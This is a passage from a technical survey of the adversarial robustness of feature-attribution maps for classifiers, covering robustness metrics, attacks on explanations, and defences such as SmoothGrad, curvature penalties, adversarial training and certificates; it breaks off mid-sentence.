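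In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests count faults in the network as faults in the attribution method. These tests require similar maps for any two inputs that look alike or are numerically close. But the network may respond to two such inputs very differently, and then the maps ought to differ too. When they added uniform noise of at most 0.05 to the pixels of one image, the network gave about half of the noisy copies a different label, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%.

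They therefore define similarity partly by the output. If $F_y(x)$ is the logit of the predicted class, the inputs similar to $x$ are

$$S = \{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho\}$$

Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(\tilde x)\|_2\big]$$

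A lower value means a steadier map. To find similar inputs, the method trains a generative adversarial network for each image on about 1,500 copies of that image. One part of the network generates pictures, and another learns to distinguish them from the original.

Kiourti and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with an accurate and an inaccurate classifier for each dataset. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers, but an older sensitivity measure did not. For example, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the inaccurate one. They conclude that OSR measures the attribution method rather than the network.

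The objection to existing tests is sound, but the experiment only weakly supports the new metric. OSR uses the raw distance between maps, so dividing every score by 100 would make a method look 100 times as robust. If the ranking of methods stays the same across networks, that may partly reflect the typical size of each method's scores.

The outputs may also differ more than the definition suggests. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a high $\delta$, which is 5 in their example pictures. With two classes, lowering the predicted class's logit by 5 while leaving the other unchanged can reduce a probability from 99.9% to 87%. As printed, their training loss decreases as the generator lowers the logit, until the drop reaches $\delta$, and it doesn't penalise larger drops. If the logit falls by 5, the sum of the integrated gradients scores must also fall by 5, so OSR penalises the method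 for a change that completeness requires.

Even a $\delta$ of zero wouldn't show whether the weakness lies in the method or in the network. In the sine example, an attacker can keep the output exactly fixed and still change the gradient, because of how this particular function curves.

Their results also show why robustness alone is a poor goal. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity, which measures how well the scores of a group of features predict the change in output from removing the group. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had low robustness but higher fidelity.

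### Searching for the worst case

The figures from *NoiseGrad* are values of max-sensitivity, a common measure of how unstable a map is. It is the largest distance that the map can move when the input stays within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\|_2$$

Some versions consider only inputs with the same predicted class. For maps in their original scale, max-sensitivity also limits how far the L2 norm and the standard deviation can change.

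The limit is only valid if the search finds the true maximum. Researchers often estimate it from random perturbations, which can miss the harmful ones. Huang, Zhao and colleagues compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, giving each 500,000 samples:

| Dataset | Max-sensitivity, random sampling | Max-sensitivity, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 |
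| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 |

The genetic algorithm works as follows:

1. Create 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image.
2. Select copies at random, favouring those that keep the label and whose maps differ most from the original.
3. Swap half of the pixel values between pairs of selected copies, then change a few values at random.
4. Repeat for 500 rounds.

It needs only the predictions and the maps, so it also works for methods that don't use gradients. On 100 MNIST images, Huang, Zhao and colleagues found that methods such as LIME and SHAP were not robust either. When the label had to stay the same, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were the most robust, while gradient times input and guided backpropagation did badly.

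This is nearly the opposite of what Kiourti and colleagues found for integrated gradients. The difference may come from the measures, since Huang, Zhao and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which is not affected by the size of the scores.

They also estimated how often a random perturbation would lower the correlation below 0.4 without changing the label. On MNIST, the estimate was about 2% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, it was about 45% in one experiment and less than one in 100 million in another, so it is hard to say how common such perturbations are.

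### Averaging gradients along a path

Huang, Zhao and colleagues say integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are steady because they use a reference point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from that point to the image, so a steep change in the network's output that occurs only near the image has little effect on the average, and steep rises and falls along the path largely cancel.

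But averaging doesn't help if the gradient changes along the whole path at once. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ again, with zeros as the baseline. Moving from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ leaves the output at exactly 1:

| Method | Map at (1, 1.01) | Map at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
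| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the variable that is smaller all along the path, which is $x_1$ at the first point and $x_2$ at the second. The norms and variance of its map don't change, because the new map contains the same scores in a different order. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are unaffected, because blanking either variable still brings the output down to 0.

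Completeness gives integrated gradients a different advantage when an attacker changes the label. As with the floor that it sets under the L1 norm, the argument starts from the sum of the scores. Let $y$ be the original prediction, $y'$ the prediction after the attack, and $I(x, c)$ the map for the logit of class $c$. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove that

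$$\tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y) - I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y') - I(x',y')\|_1\Big) \ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The right side is half the margin by which the original class led before the attack. To reverse the decision, an attacker must lower the logit of $y$, raise the logit of $y'$, or do both, by a total of at least that margin. If the maps are complete, the sum of each map changes by as much as its logit. The L1 distance between two maps can't be smaller than the difference between their sums.

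Suppose the logits are 8 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". An attacker who makes the network answer "cat" must change the two maps by an average of at least 2.5, however small the perturbation. The bound has to include both classes because the attacker could raise the "cat" logit from 3 to 8.1 and leave the "dog" map unchanged.

Boopathy and colleagues also tested attackers who change the label and try to keep the maps as similar as possible. Larger perturbations helped these attackers when similarity was measured over one class, over all classes or by L2 distance, but barely helped when it was measured by L1 distance over the original and new classes. The maps were class activation maps, which are also complete.

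Three things limit what the bound offers to someone monitoring maps:

- It requires the label to change. If both logits stay fixed, it says nothing, so it doesn't rule out the attacks on explanations described earlier.
- It compares maps of the same class. A reader who sees only the map for the predicted class compares the old "dog" map with the new "cat" map, and these can be identical if both have the same sum.
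- It limits the distance between maps, which can be large even when their norms are equal, as in the earlier example of the reversed map.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers another guarantee for attacks that change the label, for classifiers that combine predictions from random subsets of the features. If an attacker flips the label by changing no more than a set number of features, the method guarantees that a certain number of the changed features will be among the highest-scoring. It doesn't cover attacks that leave the label unchanged either.

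### Removing features instead of differentiating

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP compare the network's outputs with different features missing. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, ask how far such maps can move. They assume that the output never changes faster than some rate $L$, known as its Lipschitz constant:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

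For leave-one-out and Shapley values that fill in missing features from a fixed baseline or from the data as a whole, they prove that

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

A leave-one-out score is the difference between two outputs. Each output can change by at most $L\|x - x'\|_2$, so each score can change by at most twice that, and the vector of $d$ scores can change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\|x - x'\|_2$ in Euclidean norm. A Shapley value is an average of such differences, so the same bound holds.

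Dividing the right-hand side by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a limit for the standard deviation,

$$|\Delta \text{std. dev.}| \le 2L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

which doesn't depend on the number of features. In the sine example, $L$ is about 5.1 and the step in $x_2$ is 0.000314 long, so the standard deviation of the leave-one-out map can change by at most about 0.003. The standard deviation of the gradient map rises from 0.5 to 2.

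Lin and colleagues point out that this contrast arises because removal-based methods are stable if the output changes slowly, whereas gradient methods are stable only if the gradient changes slowly.

The output must still change slowly for the bound to be useful. If the network has adversarial examples, $L$ must be large and the bound may rule out almost nothing. Holding the prediction fixed doesn't protect a leave-one-out map either, because the attacker can change the outputs on the $d$ copies of the input that each have one feature blanked. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. They also found that training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, made Shapley maps steadier. They note that small weights limit both the slope of a network and its Hessian, so weight decay can help both kinds of attribution.

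Their matrix analysis of the summary step makes a finer distinction by measuring how much errors in the outputs for all $2^d$ subsets of features can change the map, with the errors measured by their combined L2 norm. With ten features, the largest amplification is 3.3 for leave-one-out, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally. Leave-one-out does worst because it depends on only $d + 1$ of the outputs. The Banzhaf value is the steadiest of the three but isn't complete. Among bounded methods that are complete, the Shapley value is the steadiest.

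### Inputs that no data contain

Removing features has its own weakness, because LIME and SHAP query a model on many inputs that look like nothing in the training data.

Lin and colleagues show that if two models' outputs differ by at most $\eta$ on every possible input, each of their removal-based scores, whether leave-one-out or Shapley, differs by at most $2\eta$. The gradients of such models can differ by any amount.

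But similar outputs on realistic inputs alone don't guarantee similar maps. Let $Q$ be the probability that an input with its missing features filled in is realistic, and let $B$ be the largest possible absolute output. The two models' average outputs for a given set of known features can then differ by as much as

$$\eta\,Q + 2B\,(1 - Q)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $B = 1$ and $Q = 0.95$, the limit is about 0.11. With $Q = 0.5$ it is just over 1, which does not restrict probabilities. Slack and colleagues used this gap to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features.

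Filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones closes the gap, because every query is then realistic, but it also makes the maps more sensitive to changes in the input. The constant $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change with the known ones. For two normally distributed features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.99, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M \approx 5$, which adds about 10 to the constant when $B = 1$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often strongly correlated, so the effect could be large for images.

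### Models without gradients

Decision trees are a useful test case because their output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so it can't explain the tree's predictions.

A small tree shows that SHAP maps can still change without a change in the output. Suppose the output is 1 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, with $(-1, -1)$ as the reference input. Raising $x_2$ from −0.01 to 0.01 has these effects:

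| | At (1, −0.01) | At (1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Variance of the Shapley values | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| L1 norm of leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |

When both features are positive, removing either one doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out assigns both an attribution of zero. Lin and colleagues' bound on input changes doesn't apply here because the tree's output jumps at its thresholds.

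In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) looked for this kind of change in real security classifiers. They trained random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, to detect phishing sites and malicious network traffic in four datasets. They then attacked the inputs and computed exact SHAP values.

One of the attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by nudging each feature and measuring the change in output. Most nudges don't change a tree's output, so the attack moves almost at random. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 98.0% under ZOO, compared with 98.1% without an attack. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced the average to 36.2%. A model can therefore appear robust just because an attack that needs gradients doesn't work on it.

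The ZOO perturbations still changed XGBoost's SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise this with an explainability stability index:

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in a SHAP value when the attacker may move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. On the phishing data, the index was 0.11 for XGBoost and 0.29 for the random forest.

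Rajhans and Khawarev take XGBoost's low values as evidence of substantial changes, but the index measures the shape of the curve, not its height, as they acknowledge elsewhere. A change that grows linearly gives 0.5 whether it ends at 0.001 or at 10. A value near 0 means nearly all of the change appears at the smallest perturbations. That is plausible for trees, because a small step across a threshold can have its full effect at once, but a low value doesn't show that the effect is large.

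Accuracy also depends only on labels. XGBoost's SHAP values add up to its log-odds minus an average, so if the attack moved the log-odds, the SHAP values had to change too. The study shows that SHAP maps can change when labels don't and no gradient exists, but it doesn't show how much they change when the output is fixed.

In their earlier experiments on a small neural network, SHAP values changed most for the features with the largest gradients. That fits the view that the two kinds of map share a cause in the network.

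### Attention weights

Transformers process an image as a set of patches and compute attention weights that determine how much information each patch takes from the others. Some researchers display these weights as an attribution map. A softmax makes each patch's weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so their L1 norm is always 1, although their variance and L2 norm can change.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the stability of these weights depends on their entropy. They define the sensitivity of an attention layer with weights $A$ as the largest possible change,

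$$R(A) = \max_{A'} \|A' - A\|_2$$

where $A'$ can be any weights whose entropy is above the lowest value that the layer can reach. The higher this minimum is, the smaller $R$ becomes. For example, four equal weights of ¼ could change by as much as 0.87 if all the weight moved to one patch. If the layer could produce only equal weights, they couldn't change at all.

The training method they recommend for steadier gradient maps uses a large learning rate, and it can make attention maps less steady. They found that large learning rates increase the size of the layer's weight matrices, and an earlier result implies that the lower bound on entropy then falls exponentially, so the attention weights can become more concentrated and vary over a wider range.

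This argument concerns how far the weights could move, so experiments are needed to show how far a small perturbation will move them. On a vision transformer trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, attention maps further from uniform were more sensitive to attacks. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with attention whose weights don't have to add up to one, large learning rates made the attention maps steadier as well. The improvement depended heavily on the activation function, and they present the replacement as a way to test the explanation rather than a finished solution.

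### Which exposure is specific to gradients

Only gradient maps can change without limit when the network's outputs hardly change on any input, including inputs with features removed. This vulnerability comes from differentiation, and integrated gradients reduces it without removing it. It extends to the norms and the variance of the attributions, which a small but steep ripple in the network's output can make large.

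Methods that don't use gradients share the vulnerabilities that come from the network's outputs. An attacker can use unstable outputs on slightly altered or blanked inputs to change a removal-based map. A model's owner can change its outputs on unrealistic inputs, which directly affects LIME and SHAP. Adding the same function $q$ to every logit also changes a leave-one-out map of a logit, by $q(x) - q(x_{(i)})$ for feature $i$, so explaining probabilities rather than logits is as important here as it is for gradients.

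To help tell these cases apart, one can compute gradient and leave-one-out maps of the same probability before and after a suspected input attack. If only the gradient map has changed, the attack has exploited the slope. If the leave-one-out map has changed too, the network's output has changed on the image or on at least one blanked copy, and switching to a removal-based method won't fix the problem.

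## Defences and what they do to the summaries

The least demanding defences leave the network unchanged and smooth its attribution maps. They can't reduce accuracy, because the original network still makes every prediction. But smoothing changes a map's norms and variance even without an attack, so a threshold that worked on ordinary maps may not work on smoothed ones. Other defences retrain the network, which takes time and usually reduces accuracy. Private fine-tuning and the changes tested in *DeepLeak* are instead meant to limit what maps reveal about the training data.

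### Smoothing the explanation

In 2019 Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which computes the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. Their Theorem 1 motivates this, since its bound on how far a gradient can turn is proportional to the softplus's sharpness, β. They found that a β of about 1 works well.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of noisy copies of the input instead. For a network with a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, the two methods are equivalent. The average gradient is $w$ times the share of noisy copies for which $w \cdot x$ is positive. Suppose that the noise along the direction of $w$ has the density

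$$p_\beta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\varepsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\varepsilon/2})^2}$$

Then that share is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot x/\|w\|})$, which is the slope of a softplus with sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so a lower β corresponds to more noise. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, but the two methods give similar-looking maps there. β-smoothing takes much less compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

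Dombrowski and colleagues first smoothed the maps of images that already fooled the unsmoothed method. Lowering β brought back the original map, and so did adding more noise in SmoothGrad. Because an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, they also tested 100 such attacks. The smoothed maps were further from the target than ordinary maps were, by all three similarity measures, and the changes to the images were about as visible or more so.

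These attacks may not have been as strong as possible. Five of the six attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, while five of the six on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. Smoothed maps may need fewer steps because they are easier to optimise, but a longer attack might have come closer. The comparison also used normalised maps, so it is evidence that smoothing protects the pattern of scores, but it doesn't test whether smoothing protects their size.

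Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, also found SmoothGrad robust. They explain that its noise reaches much further than the attacker's perturbation, so the method averages over nearly the same region for the original and the altered image.

### How averaging changes norms and variance

Scores of opposite sign cancel in an average but not in a norm. For any noise $\varepsilon$ and either norm,

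$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x + \varepsilon)]\big\| \le \mathbb{E}\,\|\varphi(x + \varepsilon)\|$$

The norm, standard deviation and variance of the averaged map can't exceed the averages of those quantities over the maps that went into it.

Smoothing can still raise the norm at a given image. For the one-variable network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient just above $x = 1$ is 0, but nearly half of the noisy copies fall below 1 and have a gradient of 1, so the smoothed gradient is close to 0.5.

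In the earlier sine example, the gradient is $(1,\ 5\cos(5000\,x_2))$, and one full period of the ripple is about 0.00126 long. Averaging over a full period returns the gradient to $(1, 0)$. With a limited number of random copies, the cosines only partly cancel. If the noise covers many periods, the variance has these expected values:

| Map | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| Gradient at one random point | 3.375 |
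| Average of 10 noisy copies | 0.563 |
| Average of 50 noisy copies | 0.313 |
| Exact average | 0.25 |

Switching from ordinary gradients to SmoothGrad therefore requires a new threshold, and so does changing the number of copies. The amount of noise matters just as much, because Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-(5000s)^2/2}$ on average, which is 0.88 for $s = 0.0001$ and practically zero for $s = 0.001$.

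β-smoothing has no such rule in deep networks, because it doesn't average maps of the original network. Its effect on the norms depends on the network, and a user has to measure it.

### Training with a curvature penalty

The alternative is to train a network whose gradients change slowly. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues added the size of the Hessian to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_{x} \|H(x)\|_F^2$$

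Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the Hessian's squared entries. Computing every entry would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate the sum with random vectors. If the entries of $v$ are independent standard normal numbers, then

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|_2^2$$

Each $Hv$ takes one extra backward pass, as in the attack on the variance. For $g = 3x_1 + x_2 + 10x_1x_2$, the true sum is 200. Drawing $v = (0.5, 1)$ gives an estimate of 125 and $v = (2, 0)$ gives 400, but the average over many draws approaches 200.

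They repeated their CIFAR-10 noise test, with noise of 2.5% of the input range, on small networks trained with different values of $\zeta$. These networks used softplus with $\beta = 10$ and no weight decay:

| Penalty $\zeta$ | Accuracy | Hessian norm | Correlation between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 504 | 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 85.7% | 21 | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | 84.1% | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 80.1% | 0.43 | 0.94 |

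A weak penalty more than doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy. Combining it with weight decay also raised the gradient map's correlation, from 0.32 in a plain ReLU network to 0.73. The same combination raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Weight decay alone raised the gradient map's correlation to 0.45 and accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%.

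Random noise is a much easier test than an attack that searches for the worst direction. The penalty also applies only at the training images, so the curvature may be higher a short distance from them.

In principle, a small Hessian protects both the direction and the length of the gradient, but these correlations measure only the pattern of scores.

### When the penalty only shrinks the gradients

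Joo and colleagues object that a network can satisfy such a penalty without becoming any more robust. Suppose the gradients at two neighbouring inputs are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, which are 2.83 apart. If training halves the last layer's weights and biases, the gradients become $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$, which are only 1.41 apart. The Hessian also halves. But the predicted labels and the normalised maps stay the same, so an attacker can distort the heat map just as easily.

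This kind of improvement is no use to someone monitoring a summary, because an attacker can still change the norms and the variance by the same percentages. However, shrinking also lowers the network's confidence, and the ordinary part of the training loss penalises that.

Their remedy is to penalise the angle between neighbouring gradients. The cosine robust criterion is

$$\Gamma_{\cos} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}\right)$$

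where $a$ and $b$ are the gradients at the input and at a nearby point. In the example it is 0.2 both before and after the halving. They prove that, for a small step $\epsilon$, the criterion is at most about $\epsilon\|H\|_F/\|b\|_2$. Lowering this bound means reducing the Hessian relative to the gradient.

The angle alone leaves the length of the gradient free, and Joo and colleagues worry that the gradient could shrink towards the edge of the tested region and reverse just beyond it. They therefore penalise both the angle and the ordinary distance. An identity shows how the two fit together:

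$$\|a - b\|_2^2 = \big(\|a\|_2 - \|b\|_2\big)^2 + 4\,\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2\;\Gamma_{\cos}$$

The distance has one term for the change in the L2 norm and another for the change in direction. The cosine penalty penalizes only changes in direction, so a defender who cares about norms or variance needs the distance penalty as well.

The experiments used ResNet-18 with softplus. The similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between gradient maps before and after adding random noise. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as each image is rebuilt by adding pixels in the order of their rank in the attacked map. A high score means that the attacked map still identifies the pixels that matter.

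| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Similarity | Insertion | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Similarity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.724 | 31.7 | 79.0% | 0.790 | 29.8 |
| Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 38.3 | 78.9% | 0.830 | 33.6 |
| Distance only | 93.3% | 0.908 | 43.3 | 78.0% | 0.913 | 35.4 |
| Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 48.9 | 78.0% | 0.942 | 37.0 |

The combined penalty did best, but most of the gain came from the distance penalty, even though the shrinking objection applies to it. Shrinking was therefore probably not the main problem in these networks. Training with both penalties took about four times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and five times as long on ImageNet-100. With the Hessian penalty, training took nine and fourteen times as long.

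Making the cosine penalty too strong produced maps that highlighted the edges of the picture, whatever it contained. These maps were extremely stable but had low insertion scores. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of robust training in general, that a stable map doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features.

### Larger learning rates

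Mehrpanah and colleagues train with a larger learning rate instead of adding a penalty. Suppose the loss near a solution is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ for a weight $w$, so its curvature is $\lambda$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves that solution. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore lowers the curvature limit from 20 to 10.

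This curvature describes how the loss changes with the weights, but attribution maps depend on how it changes with the input. The first layer connects the two because it uses the input only through the product $Wx$. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes this product as much as changing the weights by $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|_2^2$. If the loss is flat in the weights, it must also be fairly flat in the input, provided the weights are not too large compared with the input.

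In Proposition 1, they make a similar argument for all the layers and conclude that a larger learning rate leads, on average, to a lower maximum curvature in the input. They assume that training has nearly converged, the loss is smooth, and a quantity comparing the size of each layer's input with the layer's weights and sensitivity doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. The result doesn't guarantee low curvature at any particular image, since training averages the loss over many images.

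Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the method on Imagenette with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They report competitive accuracy with almost no extra computation. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long, and adversarial training was similarly slow. As with the penalties, lower curvature should make both the direction and the size of gradient maps more stable, but the proposition limits absolute changes, so part of the effect could come from smaller gradients. Anyone who retrains a network with a different learning rate should measure the normal range of the summary again.

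### Training on attacked inputs

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, asked whether adversarial training, which uses images altered to change the label, also protects Grad-CAM maps. They compared three standard versions with versions that add a penalty for changes to the map:

- PGD-AT trains on the altered images alone.
- TRADES balances accuracy on normal images against agreement between the predictions for normal and altered ones.
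- MART gives extra weight to images that the network finds difficult.

X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART add the map penalty to PGD-AT, TRADES and MART. An older method, RAR, penalises the difference between the maps of a normal and an altered image.

The test attack kept the prediction and tried to turn the map into a square. It could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and ran for 500 steps, with settings tuned separately for every defended network. Seven people judged sample maps to set the threshold for a successful forgery. These are the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the map-aware versions trained on this same kind of attack:

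| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Forged maps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% |

The undefended networks were at least 91.6% accurate. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training protects maps better than the specialised methods do, although they can't explain why. X-PGD-AT may have failed because of its settings, since their search found no good ones for this attack. When they trained X-PGD-AT on images altered to change the label, the square attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

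X-TRADES is an exception to their conclusion. It blocked nearly every forgery and was about eight percentage points more accurate than TRADES. But it took about six times as long per pass over the data and correctly classified only 10% of ordinary adversarial examples, compared with more than 40% for TRADES. Its maps also moved further under an attack without a fixed target. Someone might still prefer X-TRADES if they mainly fear forged squares and don't also need reliable labels.

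The combined penalty of Joo and colleagues failed to stop the square attack, and the networks trained with it were only 77.2% accurate. The penalty did much better in the original experiments, but the tests differed. Joo and colleagues didn't evaluate Grad-CAM, and their attack on ResNet-18 allowed changes of only 2/255 per pixel and ran for 100 steps. Protection for one attribution method and attack size may therefore not carry over to others.

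Hahnemann and colleagues didn't measure the variance or the norms, but the errors they reported put a loose limit on how much the spread could have changed. Under the untargeted attack, the mean squared change in the maps was at most 0.023 for the three standard versions, so the average change in standard deviation can't exceed the square root of that, about 0.15. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so there could still be a substantial change for a monitor to detect.

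They expect the findings to hold for larger networks and datasets, but *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that adversarial training made attributions more robust on small datasets and that this advantage disappeared on larger ones.

### Guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the attribution map by more than a stated amount, whereas experiments can only show that particular attacks failed.

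For a small network, one can derive a certificate by tracking ranges of values through the layers. Take $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at $(1, -0.01)$. If an attacker can move each feature by at most 0.001, $x_2$ stays negative and the gradient remains $(1, 0)$. If the limit is 0.02, $x_2$ may cross zero, so the gradient's second entry could be anything from 0 to 5 if we allow every ReLU slope from 0 to 1. The gradient's L1 norm then lies between 1 and 6, and the variance of its entries between 0 and 4. In deep networks, these ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they rule out very little.

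Bounds based on the weights have the same weakness. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) derive a bound on the Hessian norm that comes to about 760 million for a fully connected network with six layers, a weight norm of 5 in each layer and softplus with $\beta = 10$. The largest Hessian norm in the table above was 504, for a convolutional network of similar depth.

SmoothGrad allows a more useful calculation, which needs to know only that the network's output $P$ is a probability. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. The exact average map is the gradient of the smoothed probability $P_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[P(x + \varepsilon)]$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, write $z = u \cdot \varepsilon/\sigma$, which is a standard normal number. Integration by parts gives

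$$u \cdot \nabla P_\sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[P(x + \varepsilon)\,z], \qquad u \cdot H_\sigma u = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[P(x + \varepsilon)(z^2 - 1)]$$

Since $P$ lies between 0 and 1, each average is largest when $P$ is 1 wherever the other factor is positive and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed gradient therefore has an L2 norm of at most $0.40/\sigma$, and a perturbation $\delta$ can change its summaries by no more than

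$$|\Delta \text{L2 norm}| \le \frac{0.484\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad |\Delta \text{std. dev.}| \le \frac{0.484\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{d}}$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, the L2 norm cannot exceed 2.7, and a perturbation of length 0.01 can change it by at most 0.22. For perturbations longer than about 0.12, the guaranteed limit on the change is at least as large as the maximum norm. A perturbation of length 0.12, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about half a grey level out of 256. The attack of Hahnemann and colleagues could change each value by eight levels.

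The certificate covers the size of the map directly. It protects the direction only if the smoothed gradient is long enough, since a small change can reverse a very short gradient. It also applies to the exact average, so a map computed from 10 or 50 copies needs an allowance for sampling error.

### Combining several maps

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the maps of several attribution methods, so that an attacker who fools one method changes only part of the result. If each of $K$ maps has nonnegative scores that add up to 1, replacing one map moves the average by at most $2/K$ in L1 distance, which is 0.5 with four maps. An attacker who knows which methods are in the average can include them all in the loss, so the bound helps only if the attack fails on some of them.

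Attribution methods usually score features on different scales, so the largest map would dominate an average of their maps without rescaling. Rescaling discards each map's overall size, so the variance and L2 norm of the average show only how concentrated it is, and that concentration depends partly on how much the methods agree.

Taking the median of each feature's scores limits the influence of a minority of bad maps, whether they come from different methods or from noisy copies of the image. But the median doesn't follow the rule for averages. The maps $(1, 1, 0)$, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ each have an L1 norm of 2 and a variance of 0.22. Their median is $(1, 1, 1)$, with a norm of 3 and a variance of 0. A user who switches from means to medians therefore needs new thresholds.

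Neither smoothing nor combining maps prevents the network's owner from manipulating the attributions. The term $7x_1 - x_2$ from the earlier logit example has the same gradient at every input, so SmoothGrad leaves its effect on the logit map unchanged.

### Using a summary in practice

A variance or norm should be reported with the map it came from, because rearranging the map's scores doesn't change the value. The record should also include the output the map explains, the baseline, whether the scores keep their signs, how the software combines colour channels, and whether it rescales the map. For a smoothed map, it should include β, or the noise level and the number of noisy copies. The normal range has to come from ordinary inputs run through the same network with the same settings.

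To test the defence, the user should run an attack on the summary itself, through whatever smoothing is in place. Let $\varphi_s$ be the smoothed map, $p$ the vector of class probabilities and $V$ the variance. The attacker minimises

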